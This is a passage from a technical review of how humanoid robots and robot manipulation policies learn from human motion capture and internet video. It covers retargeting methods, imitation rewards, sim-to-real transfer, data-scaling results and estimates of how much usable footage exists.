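Suppose k = 1, and a person plants a foot 30 cm ahead of the pelvis and then moves the pelvis 60 cm forward. If the scale factors for the leg and the pelvis's travel are both 0.7, the target for the robot's foot, measured from the pelvis's starting point, is 0.7 × 30 = 21 cm before the pelvis moves and 0.7 × (30 − 60) + 0.7 × 60 = 21 cm afterward, so the foot stays still. If the software scaled the leg but not the pelvis's travel, the target would move from 21 cm to −21 + 60 = 39 cm, and the robot would have to slide its planted foot 18 cm forward.

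GMR then fits the robot's joint angles to these targets, much as hand retargeting does. Afterwards, it raises or lowers the whole clip so the robot's lowest point touches the floor.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, instead rule out sliding and penetration while solving for the pose. If a foot's horizontal speed in the recording is below 1 cm a second, the robot's foot may not move. No part of the robot may pass through the ground or an object, and every joint has a speed limit. Within these rules, the software preserves the arrangement of the body and its surroundings. It places points on the body, the ground and any object, and describes each point by its offset from the average position of its neighbors:

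L(p_i) = p_i − (average of the neighbors of p_i).

The software chooses the robot pose that minimizes ‖L(human point) − L(robot point)‖², summed over all points. When a person's hand holds a box, the hand's neighbors include points on the box, so the robot's hand tends to stay on the box even though the robot's arm is shorter. The team can change the box's size or position and solve again, which turns one recording into many training examples.

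Reinforcement learning can correct some retargeting errors, but not all. Araújo and colleagues converted 21 motions from a motion-capture studio in four ways and trained a separate policy on each result. For 14 of the motions, all four versions worked almost perfectly in simulation. But on a run with stops and starts, policies succeeded in 98% of attempts with GMR, 20% with a method that let the robot's legs pass through each other, and 17% with another older method. That method also put the robot as much as 60 cm below the floor during one dance, which the policy never completed. GMR also produced errors, including sudden jumps in the waist angle that cut success on another dance to 51% in one simulator. Motion estimated from video would probably contain more errors than these studio recordings.

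### Rewarding the robot for keeping up

*DeepMimic* established the basic training method, using simulated characters and mostly studio recordings. Thirty times a second, the policy receives the state of the body and how far through the motion it should be, and outputs target joint angles. The imitation reward at each step is

r = 0.65 r_pose + 0.10 r_speed + 0.15 r_ends + 0.10 r_mass,

where

r_pose = exp(−2 Σⱼ ‖q̂ⱼ ⊖ qⱼ‖²),
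r_speed = exp(−0.1 Σⱼ ‖v̂ⱼ − vⱼ‖²),
r_ends = exp(−40 Σₑ ‖p̂ₑ − pₑ‖²),
r_mass = exp(−10 ‖ĉ − c‖²).

Symbols with hats come from the reference. For joint j, q is the rotation, ⊖ gives the angle between two rotations, and v is the turning speed. pₑ gives the positions of the hands and feet in meters, and c is the body's center of mass. Each term is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. If one foot is 10 cm out of place, r_ends falls to e^(−0.4), or about 0.67, which lowers the total reward by 0.05. If one joint is off by half a radian (29°), r_pose falls to about 0.61, which lowers the total by 0.26.

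The reward has no separate term for staying upright, but the policy learns to balance because falling reduces its reward. A character that falls stops matching the reference, and if its torso or head hits the ground, the attempt ends with no further reward. Attempts also start from random points in the recording. A character that always started a backflip from standing would need a good jump before it could learn that landing earns reward, but one that sometimes starts in midair can practice landing from the start of training.

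Later the same year, *SFV* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) replaced the studio recordings with YouTube clips. Simulated characters learned more than 20 skills, including cartwheels and a vault, each from a single clip of under three seconds. The poses estimated from the video contained errors, so starting an attempt from one could put the character in a bad position. Letting training adjust the starting poses too raised the score on a backflip from 0.60 to 0.74 out of 1. The clips showed one person filmed by a mostly still camera, and the team tested the policies only in simulation.

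### From the simulator to a real robot

A real robot never behaves exactly like the simulated one, so teams vary properties such as mass, friction and sensor noise at random during training. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work with the real values. Most teams then run the policy on the robot without further training. Araújo and colleagues cite ASAP, a 2025 project on agile humanoid movement, as an exception. ASAP brings the simulator's physics closer to the real robot's.

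VideoMimic used this approach to transfer skills from ordinary video to a G1. The team recorded 123 smartphone videos of people climbing stairs, stepping onto blocks, sitting down and standing up. The policy first learned to imitate studio recordings, then to imitate the people in the videos on the reconstructed terrain. Without the studio recordings, it learned much less, partly because the poses estimated from video were often unbalanced or overlapped the scenery.

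In the final stages of training, Allshire and colleagues removed the target poses. The policy received only the robot's own sensor readings, a height map of the nearby ground and a direction from a joystick. It had to use the shape of the surroundings to choose whether to step, climb or sit. On the real robot, the same policy climbed and descended stairs, crossed rough ground and used chairs. The team reported no success rates for these demonstrations and described some of the movements as jerky. They also had to discard videos in which the reconstruction had smoothed away narrow stair treads.

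### Studio recordings or internet video?

Only one of the main projects trained on internet video, and it never reached a real robot.

| Project | Human motion used in training | Internet video? | Results on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepMimic* | Mostly studio recordings | No | None |
| *SFV* | YouTube clips | Yes | None |
| VideoMimic | Studio recordings, then 123 phone videos | No | Stairs, rough ground and chairs |
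| *OmniRetarget* | Studio recordings | No | Up to 30 seconds of parkour and object carrying |
| *SONIC* | About 700 hours of studio recordings | No | 123 of 124 motions |

*OmniRetarget*'s parkour policy could not see the obstacles. It followed a reference closely, so the obstacles had to be where the reference expected them.

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained one policy to follow almost any motion. They retargeted the studio recordings to the G1, kept 611 hours, and trained on 128 GPUs for a week. The policy failed once in 124 attempts on the real robot and never when they ran the same motions in simulation. An attempt counted as a failure if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot differed from the reference by more than 25 cm, so the test detects falls but not drifting off course. The average error at the feet rose from 2.9 cm in simulation to 5.4 cm on the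 robot, while the upper body was almost as accurate as in simulation.

*SONIC* also suggests that motion from video is usable. In simulation, its policy followed 97.2% of 68,326 motions from PHUMA, a collection estimated from video, although it had been trained only on studio data. Two earlier policies followed 73.8% and 78.5%, but they were trained on different data, so the gap doesn't show which of *SONIC*'s changes helped. Luo and colleagues also connected their policy to software that estimates a person's pose from a webcam at least 60 times a second, and the robot copied the person live. *MoViC* (2026) does the same with software that estimates the pose ten times a second and extrapolates the motion to provide the 50 targets a second that the robot needs.

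Since studio data already works well, more hours of ordinary walking and dancing on video may add little. *SONIC* improved with more data, but *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) cites a study in which a carefully selected set of motions trained a better policy than a larger unfiltered one. Video seems more useful for showing how people move through places that a studio lacks. Luo and colleagues removed stair climbing and sitting from their data because the robot couldn't perform them. VideoMimic could learn both because it reconstructed the stairs and chairs along with the people.

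New tools make it easier to switch between sources of human motion. *Adapt Human Motion for Robots with NVIDIA SOMA Retargeter* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes open-source software that adapts human motion to five models of humanoid robot. The motion can come from a studio, a single-camera video or a program that generates movement from text. The software scales the motion, solves for the joint angles, steadies the planted feet and exports the result for training policies such as *SONIC*.

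Some movements remain difficult for robots regardless of the source. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) compared GMR with a simpler retargeting method on motions generated from text. GMR kept the robot upright in 86.0% of attempts and the simpler method in 83.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The simpler method did better on walking, and GMR did better on squatting and bending. Even with both methods and eight attempts at each motion, the robot fell on seven of the 30 squatting and bending prompts. Those seven involved sitting, kneeling or bending deeply.

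Much more internet video is now available for such training. Deng and Zhou label clips in HumanNet "robot-ready" if the retargeting error is below 15 mm and more than 60% of the frames are usable. This test measures how well the poses fit a robot's skeleton, not whether a robot could perform them without falling. Their experiment used first-person video for manipulation, so it didn't test this either.

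### Walking while handling objects

A robot that carries a box has to coordinate its legs, back and hands. Most first-person datasets record only the hands, and most studio datasets have no matching view from the person's head. *λ0* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, introduces HumanVerse, a dataset that combines whole-body movement with a first-person view. It contains 500 hours of people doing 827 types of task in homes, shops, offices and outdoor areas, all recorded for the purpose. The people wore a headset, body trackers and a camera at the height of the G1's head camera, and software estimated their finger movements from the video.

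λ0 is a vision-language-action model that controls the robot's body through *SONIC*. Instead of commanding each joint, it outputs a code of 64 numbers that represents the intended motion, and *SONIC* keeps the robot balanced while carrying it out. Luo and colleagues had already shown that such codes are easier for a model to predict than body poses. On three tasks, their robot succeeded in 68% of trials on average with codes and 27% with poses.

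Grasping requires more accuracy than following a motion without falling. On about an hour of the human recordings, the simulated robot's end effectors were 17 cm from their targets on average, which hardly matters in a dance but is enough to miss a cup. Xu and colleagues corrected the robot's reference poses, then repeatedly ran the motion in simulation and adjusted the codes to reduce the remaining error, which brought the average down to 3.8 cm. They also replaced the people's forearms in the video with images of the robot's arms.

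λ0 learned hand motion from existing first-person datasets, then whole-body motion from HumanVerse, and finally the test tasks from teleoperated demonstrations. The team removed parts of the human data while keeping the robot demonstrations the same, and ran ten trials on each of four real-world tasks, such as moving a box and putting a chair in place.

| Human data used | Successes in 40 trials |
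|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Hand motion only | 9 |
| Whole-body motion only | 20 |
| Both | 25 |

Adding whole-body recordings to the hand data raised the number of successes from 9 to 25, too large a difference to be luck. Adding hand data to the whole-body recordings added only five successes, which could be chance. π0.5, the strongest outside model by this measure, succeeded 16 times. The comparison supports recording the whole body, but it gives little evidence about video recorded without body trackers.

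Xu and colleagues also tested policies trained without robot demonstrations of the task. On closing a laptop and pulling a curtain, the average score was 53.3% with 200 human demonstrations, compared with 60.0% with 50 robot demonstrations. Each human demonstration took about 33 seconds of labor and each robot demonstration about 141, including setup and resets, for a total of about 1.9 hours for the human data and 2.0 for the robot data. On these two tasks, human recording saved little labor for a similar result, though the team didn't need a robot at every recording site.

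### Practicing beyond the human reference

Imitation alone doesn't train a policy to do better than the person in the recording. The robotics company Skild AI instead used human motion as a starting point, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Its S1 model first learned to dribble and kick in drills, each with its own reward and a human reference. It then played soccer in simulation against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. In this stage the objective was to score goals, and the model received no further demonstrations.

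After more than 140 years of simulated play, the policy could dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after falling. Skild reports that the policy also plays against people and other robots in the real world, and footage shows a G1 playing against a person. Skild gave no separate rewards for these tactics during self-play, so they did not come from imitating a recorded match. Skild had not yet published its detailed training methods or explained how it transferred the policy to the robot. It is unclear how much the human drills contributed without a version trained from scratch for comparison.

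## Does more human video make better robots, and by how much?

Robots did better with more human video in nearly every study that varied the amount. They gained most in conditions missing from their own training data, such as new backgrounds. In several of the experiments, each tenfold increase in video added about the same amount of performance, a pattern known as log-linear scaling. For success rates, the equation is

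S = a + b log₁₀ H,

where S is the success rate in percent, H is the number of hours of human video, and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. If b is 10, going from 100 to 1,000 hours adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 9,000 hours.

The studies measured prediction loss, task success, or both. Prediction loss is the average error when a model predicts movements in recordings it hasn't seen, so researchers can calculate it without running a robot. To measure task success, they have the robot attempt the task. An early mistake can put the robot in a situation that no recording covers, so a lower loss is a good sign but doesn't show how many more tasks the robot will complete.

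### Prediction loss

For *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues pretrained a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. They measured how well each version predicted people's wrist and finger movements in 2,000 other recordings. The loss fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours, with an R² of 0.9983 (1 would be a perfect fit). The versions trained on 1,000 and 2,000 hours stopped improving early or got worse, because they were learning details of their own clips that didn't carry over to new ones. The published equation for the line, 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, is no use for forecasting because, with D in hours, it gives a negative loss above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error.

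That loss measures how well a model predicts people. In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues measured loss on robot recordings instead. They pretrained WAMs on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video from HumanNet and post-trained each one on 15 tasks recorded with AgiBot robots. With more human video, the loss on new recordings of those tasks fell from 0.0080 to 0.0067. On 25 tasks absent from post-training, it fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204. Straight lines fitted these results fairly well, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.94.

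With 5,000 hours, the losses were 35% and 24% lower than without this pretraining, which implies losses of about 0.0103 and 0.0268 at zero hours. In both cases, more than half of the improvement therefore came from the first 100 hours.

### Task success

Zheng and colleagues also post-trained each version of their model on five tasks and tested it on a real robot. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores give partial credit, so they are not success rates. In the card-sorting task, for example, a robot that picked up one card but never placed it scored 0.5. The team left out mid-training for this comparison, so the improvement did not depend on the matched human and robot recordings that the full system used.

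*Open-HumanWAM* covers a wider range and counts only complete successes. Ma and colleagues tested each model in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulation, again after post-training on 50 robot demonstrations per task. In their simpler setup, the model chose movements without generating future video. As human video increased from 100 to 10,000 hours, this model's success rate rose from 71.2% to 80.0% in familiar scenes and from 25.2% to 58.1% with new backgrounds. For each tenfold increase in video, the fitted lines rose 4.4 percentage points in familiar scenes, 15.9 with new backgrounds and 10.2 under full randomization.

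A stronger model generated future video before choosing movements, and described hand positions in the camera's frame instead of relative to where the hand started. In familiar scenes, it succeeded in 87.9% of trials without any human video, and between 87.4% and 89.0% with it. In changed scenes, adding human video made a large difference.

| Human video | New backgrounds | Full randomization |
|---|---|---|
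| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Here too, much of the gain came from the first 100 hours. With new backgrounds, they added 20 points, compared with 24 for the next 49,900 hours.

On a real robot, the team compared only two models, one pretrained on all 50,000 hours of human video and one trained without human video. Across four tasks, including towel folding, the video-trained model raised successes in 40 trials from 23 to 35 in familiar conditions and from 1 to 27 with a different tablecloth or lighting. These results agree with the simulation about where human video helps, but two models are too few to show the shape of the curve.

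The simulated curve mixes the effects of more data and more computing. Ma and colleagues increased the number of examples in each training step from 512 for the smallest collection to 8,192 for the largest, because longer training on small collections soon stopped helping and could even do harm. For each test, they also reported the best result among several saved versions of each model, which probably raised all the scores a little.

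In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, a report from the company GigaAI, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of first-person video with hand tracking. They kept the amount of training the same by repeating the smaller collections. They then tested a robot with multi-fingered hands on tidying a table, dealing cards, preparing juice and picking up eggs. Success rose with each increase in video, from 40 of 80 trials with no human video to 52 of 80 with all of it. The 12 extra successes are probably not luck, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 15 percentage points.

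Nearly all of that gain depended on the motion labels. Training on the full video collection without labels led to 42 successes, compared with 45 when wrist paths were added and 52 when finger joint angles were added. Hours of plain video and hours of labeled video therefore belong on separate curves.

### A million hours

The largest experiment is from Dyna Robotics (2026), which in August announced DYNA-2, a WAM trained on more than a million hours of first-person human video. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, an independent newsletter article, the company trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours. It first tested them on 39 tasks without training them on any robot data, and every score improved with more video. It then trained them on robot data for 14 tasks and tested them again.

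| Human video | Aggregate score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 hours | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 hours | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 53% | 90% |

The aggregate rose by an average of 11 points per tenfold increase in human data, similar to the rates in *Open-HumanWAM*. Four amounts of data are too few to establish that the improvement is smooth and predictable "with every added hour of human data", as Dyna Robotics describes it, and the lockbox result was not smooth.

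The lockbox task may also account for most of the gain in the last step. If it was one of the 14 tasks and the aggregate is a simple average, its jump from 0% to 90% added 90/14, or about 6.4 points, to the aggregate. The aggregate rose by only 8 points, so the other 13 tasks would have gained less than 2 points each on average from 900,000 more hours.

Gradual improvement can still produce a sudden jump in success rate. Suppose a task has five steps and the robot fails if it gets any of them wrong. If its chance of completing each step rises from 60% to 98%, its chance of completing the task rises from 8% to 90%. Prediction loss could fall steadily while the success rate stayed near zero and then rose sharply. This makes it hard to predict which tasks robots will be able to do after the next tenfold increase.

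Dyna chose the tasks and scored the attempts itself. A company that picks its own tests can favor the ones where its method looks best, even unintentionally. DYNA-2 is therefore weaker evidence than a result on a public benchmark, although no public benchmark covers a comparable range.

### Studies that found small gains

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained both a VLA and a WAM on between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video, while keeping the robot data fixed. With more video, errors in predicting how far a real robot's wrists would move fell by about 20%, but errors in predicting wrist rotation and fingertip positions did not fall consistently. After post-training, the VLA's success rate in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and the WAM's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so the gains are 13 and 14 more successes, and either gain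 on its own could be due to chance.

The team suspects that only large motions carry over, because the hand labels contain errors and human and robot hands differ. This seems to conflict with *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, where finger labels helped more than anything else, but the two studies asked different questions. Ma and colleagues compared a full collection with and without finger labels, while Yuan and colleagues tested whether more hours of labeled video improved finger predictions. A model might get most of the benefit of finger labels from a modest amount of video. The tests also differed, because the *EgoStudy* models had seen robot data from the same simulated kitchen in both pretraining and post-training. Human video also helped little in familiar scenes in *Open-HumanWAM*.

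*Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark on which even strong models fail most tasks. With the human video limited to a fixed set of 500 kinds of task, going from 1,000 to 4,000 hours raised the generalization score from 5.0 to 7.8 and the long-task score from 12.0 to 16.2. Tripling the video to 12,000 hours by adding rarer tasks, up to 6,000 in all, brought no further gain on these measures (7.0 and 16.2), and scores for precise work fell. Ma and colleagues also list *OpenWAM* (2026) among studies with limited or inconsistent gains, although its final model, trained on human and robot data together, performed well.

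The size of the effect varies widely between studies.

| Study | Hours of human video | Test | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (*EgoScale*) | 1,000 to 20,000 | Five real tasks, with partial credit | 32 |
| Ma and colleagues (*Open-HumanWAM*), simpler setup | 100 to 10,000 | Simulation, new backgrounds | 16 |
| Dyna Robotics (DYNA-2) | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 14 tasks of the company's choice | 11 |
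| Ma and colleagues (*Open-HumanWAM*), stronger setup | 100 to 50,000 | Simulation, new backgrounds | 9 |
| Yuan and colleagues (*EgoStudy*) | 18 to 1,850 | Simulated kitchen | 3 |

LAPT-Scale improved about as fast as EgoScale between 1,000 and 5,000 hours, but it ran only 60 trials at each amount of video. These rates can't be used to rank the methods because they also depend on scoring and task difficulty. Progress shows up earlier when scoring gives partial credit. A success rate has little room to rise if it starts near 90%, and it rises slowly if the tasks are so hard that the robot nearly always fails.

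### Is an hour of human video worth an hour of robot data?

Published studies disagree on whether an hour of human video is worth more or less than an hour of robot recordings. Deng and Zhou found that 1,000 hours of human video from HumanNet did about as well as 100 hours of robot recordings, so one robot hour was worth about ten human hours. *HumanScale* and *Open-HumanWAM* found human video better, hour for hour. Deng and Zhou also worked on both of these later studies, so differences in laboratory practice are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

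In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues compared 5,000 hours of human video with 5,000 hours of robot recordings. After post-training, the loss on the 15 tasks used in post-training was 0.0067 with human video and 0.0071 with robot recordings, a small difference. On the 25 other tasks, it was 0.0204 with human video and 0.0254 with robot recordings. More robot recordings didn't help on those 25 tasks, where the loss stayed near 0.025 at every amount. Since 100 hours of human video did better there than 5,000 hours of robot recordings, by this measure no exchange rate between the two exists.

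The 24% lower loss and the 52.5% and 90% higher success rates in the paper's abstract compare pretraining on human video with no pretraining at all. The abstract's phrase "with the same amount of pretraining data" makes the advantage look larger than it was, because it suggests a comparison with robot data. Compared with pretraining on robot data, pretraining on human video gave a loss about 20% lower on the unfamiliar tasks and 6% lower on the familiar ones. The real-robot trials did not include a model pretrained on robot data.

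*Open-HumanWAM* repeated the comparison, measuring task success in simulation. With 100 hours of each, robot data did slightly better in changed scenes, but from 500 hours upward, human video did better in every test. With 5,000 hours of each, the success rate with new backgrounds was 52.3% for human video and 45.6% for robot data. Under full randomization, the rates were 27.6% and 22.4%. Training on 1,000 hours of human video also beat training on 5,000 hours of robot data in every test, so in this comparison an hour of human video was worth at least five hours of robot data.

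The amount of data could explain part of the disagreement. A small robot collection has the advantage of showing robot arms and real commands. As the collection grows, it mostly repeats the same workstations, while human video keeps adding new places and objects. Deng and Zhou's comparison used 100 robot hours, the only amount at which *Open-HumanWAM* also found robot data slightly ahead in changed scenes.

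The value of robot recordings also depends on which robot made them. In *Open-HumanWAM*, the robot data for pretraining came from a mix of robots, and the test used a different one. Ma and colleagues also left out the robots' wrist cameras, which show the gripper up close. Recordings of the test robot doing similar work should help much more, as Kareer and colleagues found for clearing a table.

Training after pretraining may matter most. In all the comparisons that favored human video, the model later received robot demonstrations, which could teach it how the robot moves. *Open-HumanWAM* also introduces a second model, HumanWAM-Goal, that can attempt tasks without such demonstrations. It receives a picture of the desired result along with the instruction. The paper tests it on a simulated robot that it had never controlled.

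| Robot data | Human video | Success without demonstrations | Success after 50 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,005 hours | None | 2.8% | 59.9% |
| 14,618 hours | None | 11.5% | 70.8% |
| 14,618 hours | 45,938 hours | 13.9% | 74.4% |

The last column gives results under full randomization, and the column before it averages familiar and randomized scenes. Without demonstrations, about 12,600 extra hours of robot data added 8.7 points, while nearly 46,000 hours of human video added 2.5. Per hour, the robot data added about 13 times as many points, close to Deng and Zhou's ratio. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the human video was added last, when each additional point was harder to gain.

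The results are different after post-training. Raising the robot data from 8,475 to 14,618 hours left success under full randomization at about 71%. Adding the human video then raised it by 3.6 points. Robot data seems more useful for teaching a robot to act at all, and human video for preparing it for new surroundings once it can act.

The team also tested HumanWAM-Goal on a real robot without demonstrations, with 200 trials over 20 tasks. Successes rose from 40 with robot data alone to 52 with 15,901 hours of human video and 61 with 45,938 hours. Raising the share of robot examples in each training step from about a quarter to half increased success on the ten harder tasks from 19% to 27%, but reduced it on the ten easier ones from 42% to 31%.

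### More hours or more variety?

Ma and colleagues built two series of video collections to separate the effect of variety from that of duration. Both series ended with the same 5,000 hours of video. In one, every collection covered the same 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes, so extra hours only added more examples of each. In the other, variety grew with the hours, starting from 62 tasks in 222 scenes at 100 hours. Performance improved faster when variety grew, gaining 4.7 points more per tenfold increase in hours in tests with new backgrounds and 4.5 points more under full randomization.

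The results from Ma and colleagues suggest that someone with a fixed number of hours should spread them over many tasks from the start, although the researchers themselves conclude that variety and duration should grow together. Both lines end at the same collection, so the steeper one must start lower. The slopes imply that 100 hours spread over thousands of tasks beat 100 hours of 62 tasks by about 8 points in changed scenes.

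Yuan and colleagues found an even larger effect. A model pretrained only on EgoDex had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist-position error of one pretrained on a similar amount of video from several sources. *Ego4WAM* is a partial exception. At 2,000 and 4,000 hours, Sun and colleagues got better scores on several measures from video of the 500 most common tasks than from a wider selection. The wider selections added increasingly rare tasks, so variety may help less as the added tasks become less like those the robot will be asked to do.

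### How many robot demonstrations can it replace?

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of robot demonstrations. With ten per task, the success rate in familiar scenes was 34.5% without human video, 44.2% with 500 hours and 50.1% with 5,000. With new backgrounds, ten times as much human video more than made up for halving the number of robot demonstrations. A model with 5,000 hours of video and 25 demonstrations per task succeeded in 42.0% of trials, compared with 37.9% for one with 500 hours and 50 demonstrations.

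The labor saving is modest. Using 25 fewer demonstrations for each of the benchmark's 50 tasks saves 1,250 in total. If each took 141 seconds of work, as Xu and colleagues measured on a real robot for *λ0*, that would save about 49 hours of labor in exchange for 4,500 more hours of video. The trade makes sense only if the video is very cheap or if many robots and tasks share the same pretrained model. Both are plausible, since developers can reuse a pretrained model but have to collect demonstrations for each new task.

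Human video can't replace all of the robot demonstrations in these systems. On a cloth-folding task, Sun and colleagues cut robot demonstrations from 300 to 100 and recovered 80% success by adding 500 human demonstrations of the same task. With 20 robot demonstrations, the same human data was not enough, and the policy reached 80% again only after mid-training on a broad collection of human video and about 90 hours of other robot data. Because the team added both at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the human video alone.

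### How far can the lines be extended?

It is tempting to extend these lines to the point where robots become reliable. In the stronger *Open-HumanWAM* setup, success under full randomization rose by 21.4 points, from 21.5% to 42.9%, as the video increased 500-fold. Since log₁₀ 500 is about 2.7, this is

21.4 / 2.7 ≈ 7.9 points per tenfold increase.

At 7.9 points per tenfold increase in video, raising the success rate from 42.9% to 90% would take about six more tenfold increases. Starting from 50,000 hours, that is roughly 40 billion hours of video, or more than four million years of continuous footage. With new backgrounds alone, success rose by 8.9 points per tenfold increase, and reaching 90% would take about 4 million hours.

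A small change in the slope greatly changes these estimates. Between 5,000 and 50,000 hours, success under full randomization rose by 10.7 points, more than the average gain per tenfold increase across the whole range. At that rate, reaching 90% success would take about 1.3 billion hours, one thirtieth of the first estimate. The experiment covers a 500-fold range of data, and the first estimate extrapolates nearly a million-fold beyond it.

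A straight-line trend also can't continue forever, because success can't exceed 100%. If it held, EgoScale's completion scores would pass their maximum before 200,000 hours. The trend could flatten well before scores reach the maximum if the remaining failures come from something video can't show, such as how hard to grip. It could also steepen for a while, as it did on the lockbox task, if many tasks are close to the point where the robot starts to succeed.

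The more important problem is that the lines hold everything else fixed, including model size, the number of robot demonstrations and the training method. Ma and colleagues changed several parts of the method while keeping the human video at 1,000 hours. Each row gives success under full randomization.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generating future video and describing hand positions in the camera's frame | 22.4% | 28.6% |
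| Also varying the appearance of the robot's training images | 28.6% | 51.5% to 54.1% |

In the simpler setup, giving all sources the same axes had helped nearly as much as ten times more video would have. The last change in the table, photometric augmentation, usually means randomly altering the brightness, contrast and color of training images. The technique is old and takes almost no extra effort, yet it added at least 23 points, the gain the line predicts from about 800 times as much human video. A model trained with augmentation on 1,000 hours of human video beat one trained without it on 50,000 hours.

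The figures with and without augmentation come from two separate experiments with otherwise similar settings, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The model may also learn some of the same things from augmentation as from human video, since both expose it to scenes that look different. If so, human video would help less for a team that already uses augmentation.

A poor choice of training method can also undo some of the benefit of video. When the team added wrist cameras to the simpler setup during post-training, success with new backgrounds fell from 46.1% to about 34%, because the model had learned only from head cameras. The drop was three quarters as large as the gain that ten times as much video would have produced.

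HumanWAM-Goal shows how quickly better methods can exceed the line's predictions. It used 45,938 hours of human video, along with a larger video generator, robot data, goal pictures and augmentation, and succeeded in 84.6% of trials under full randomization. According to the line, that success rate would have required about 9 billion hours of human video.

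## How much usable video is there, and who can get it?

YouTube holds roughly 2.5 billion hours of video, based on the research firm Omdia's estimate of 280,000 years of footage, reported in Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). YouTube says that users add more than 20 million videos a day. It last gave a total length for uploads in February 2023, when users were adding more than 500 hours a minute, or 720,000 hours a day, according to Elite Content Marketer's *YouTube statistics*. At that pace, Omdia's total would take a little over nine years to build up, which is plausible for a site that opened in 2005 and grew quickly.

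Much of this footage is useless for training robots, because it shows people talking to the camera, playing video games or performing music. The share that shows hands or whole bodies doing physical work from a usable angle is unknown. YouTube has about 25 million hours of such video if the share is one hour in a hundred, or 2.5 million if it is one in a thousand.

Either amount would be large compared with the collections used so far. If methods stayed the same, the trend in Ma and colleagues' *Open-HumanWAM* would reach 90% success with new backgrounds at roughly 4 million hours, which is less than the larger amount. Reaching the same success rate under full randomization would take 40 billion hours, 16 times as much video as there is on YouTube.

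### What one large crawl found

HumanNet, released in May 2026, contains a million hours of video gathered through a deliberate search. That equals 0.04% of Omdia's total for YouTube, although some of the video came from elsewhere. Deng and Zhou searched by keyword and also crawled whole channels, dropping those that were off topic or showed people only passively.

Ma and colleagues note in *HumanScale* that more than 800,000 of the hours are first-person. That share reflects how the videos were collected, since the crawl used a separate list of first-person videos that was built for it. The remaining 200,000 hours or so therefore don't indicate how much third-person video exists.

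HumanNet's "robot-ready" test measures how well the motion in a clip fits a robot's skeleton. It is most informative for third-person clips, because first-person clips usually show little more than the hands and forearms. The test is also fairly loose, since a ten-second clip can pass with almost four seconds of unusable frames.

*Open-HumanWAM* gives the best available indication of how much first-person video survives filtering. Ma and colleagues started with 90,275 hours from HumanNet, about a ninth of its first-person footage, and combined what they kept with four other collections.

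| Collection | Hours before | Hours kept | Share kept | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanNet (internet video) | 90,275 | 40,744 | 45% | 5 seconds |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | 11,194 | 7,082 | 63% | 73 seconds |
| Gen-HumanEgo | 1,847 | 1,815 | 98% | 146 seconds |
| EgoDex | 829 | 335 | 40% | 7 seconds |
| EgoVerse | 143 | 25 | 17% | 13 seconds |

The share of first-person internet video that Ma and colleagues kept, 45%, depended on more than quality. They attribute it to "curation and corpus selection", and the five collections add up to exactly 50,000 hours, so they evidently trimmed the data to a target size. They also kept a smaller share of EgoDex, even though its makers recorded it with a headset specifically to show hands at work. If the 45% applied to all of HumanNet's first-person video, about 360,000 hours would remain. More demanding methods would keep far less. The system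 in *Do as I Do*, which has to reconstruct the handled object as well as the hand, could use only 4% of the clips its developers sampled.

HumanNet's episodes are also very short. People edit the videos they post, and Deng and Zhou's software cuts them further wherever the scene changes. The episodes may show someone cracking an egg and someone else turning an omelet, but they rarely show one person making breakfast from start to finish.

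### Paying people to wear cameras

Companies can now commission first-person video faster than anyone has scraped it. Figure's Index app pays people to film themselves working at home or in a business. When Figure made the project public in August 2026, users were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, according to its *Introducing Index*. That is 43,200 hours a day, about 6% of YouTube's last published upload rate and enough to match HumanNet's first-person footage in under three weeks. By October the number of clips had risen from 16 million to 37.5 million, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026), a report from the Chinese business site 虎嗅.

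These are uploads before any filtering. Figure's software screens them for quality, and analysts then audit samples to catch people trying to cheat. Next, the software discards clips that closely resemble earlier ones, rebalances the tasks and writes captions. Figure doesn't state how much video is left. It built the app after trying to buy data from vendors, who couldn't supply enough volume, variety or quality.

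Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes another source of places to film, a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes as well as offices and warehouses. Tesla has also turned to video recorded by workers wearing cameras to train its humanoid, Optimus, according to press reports in 2025.

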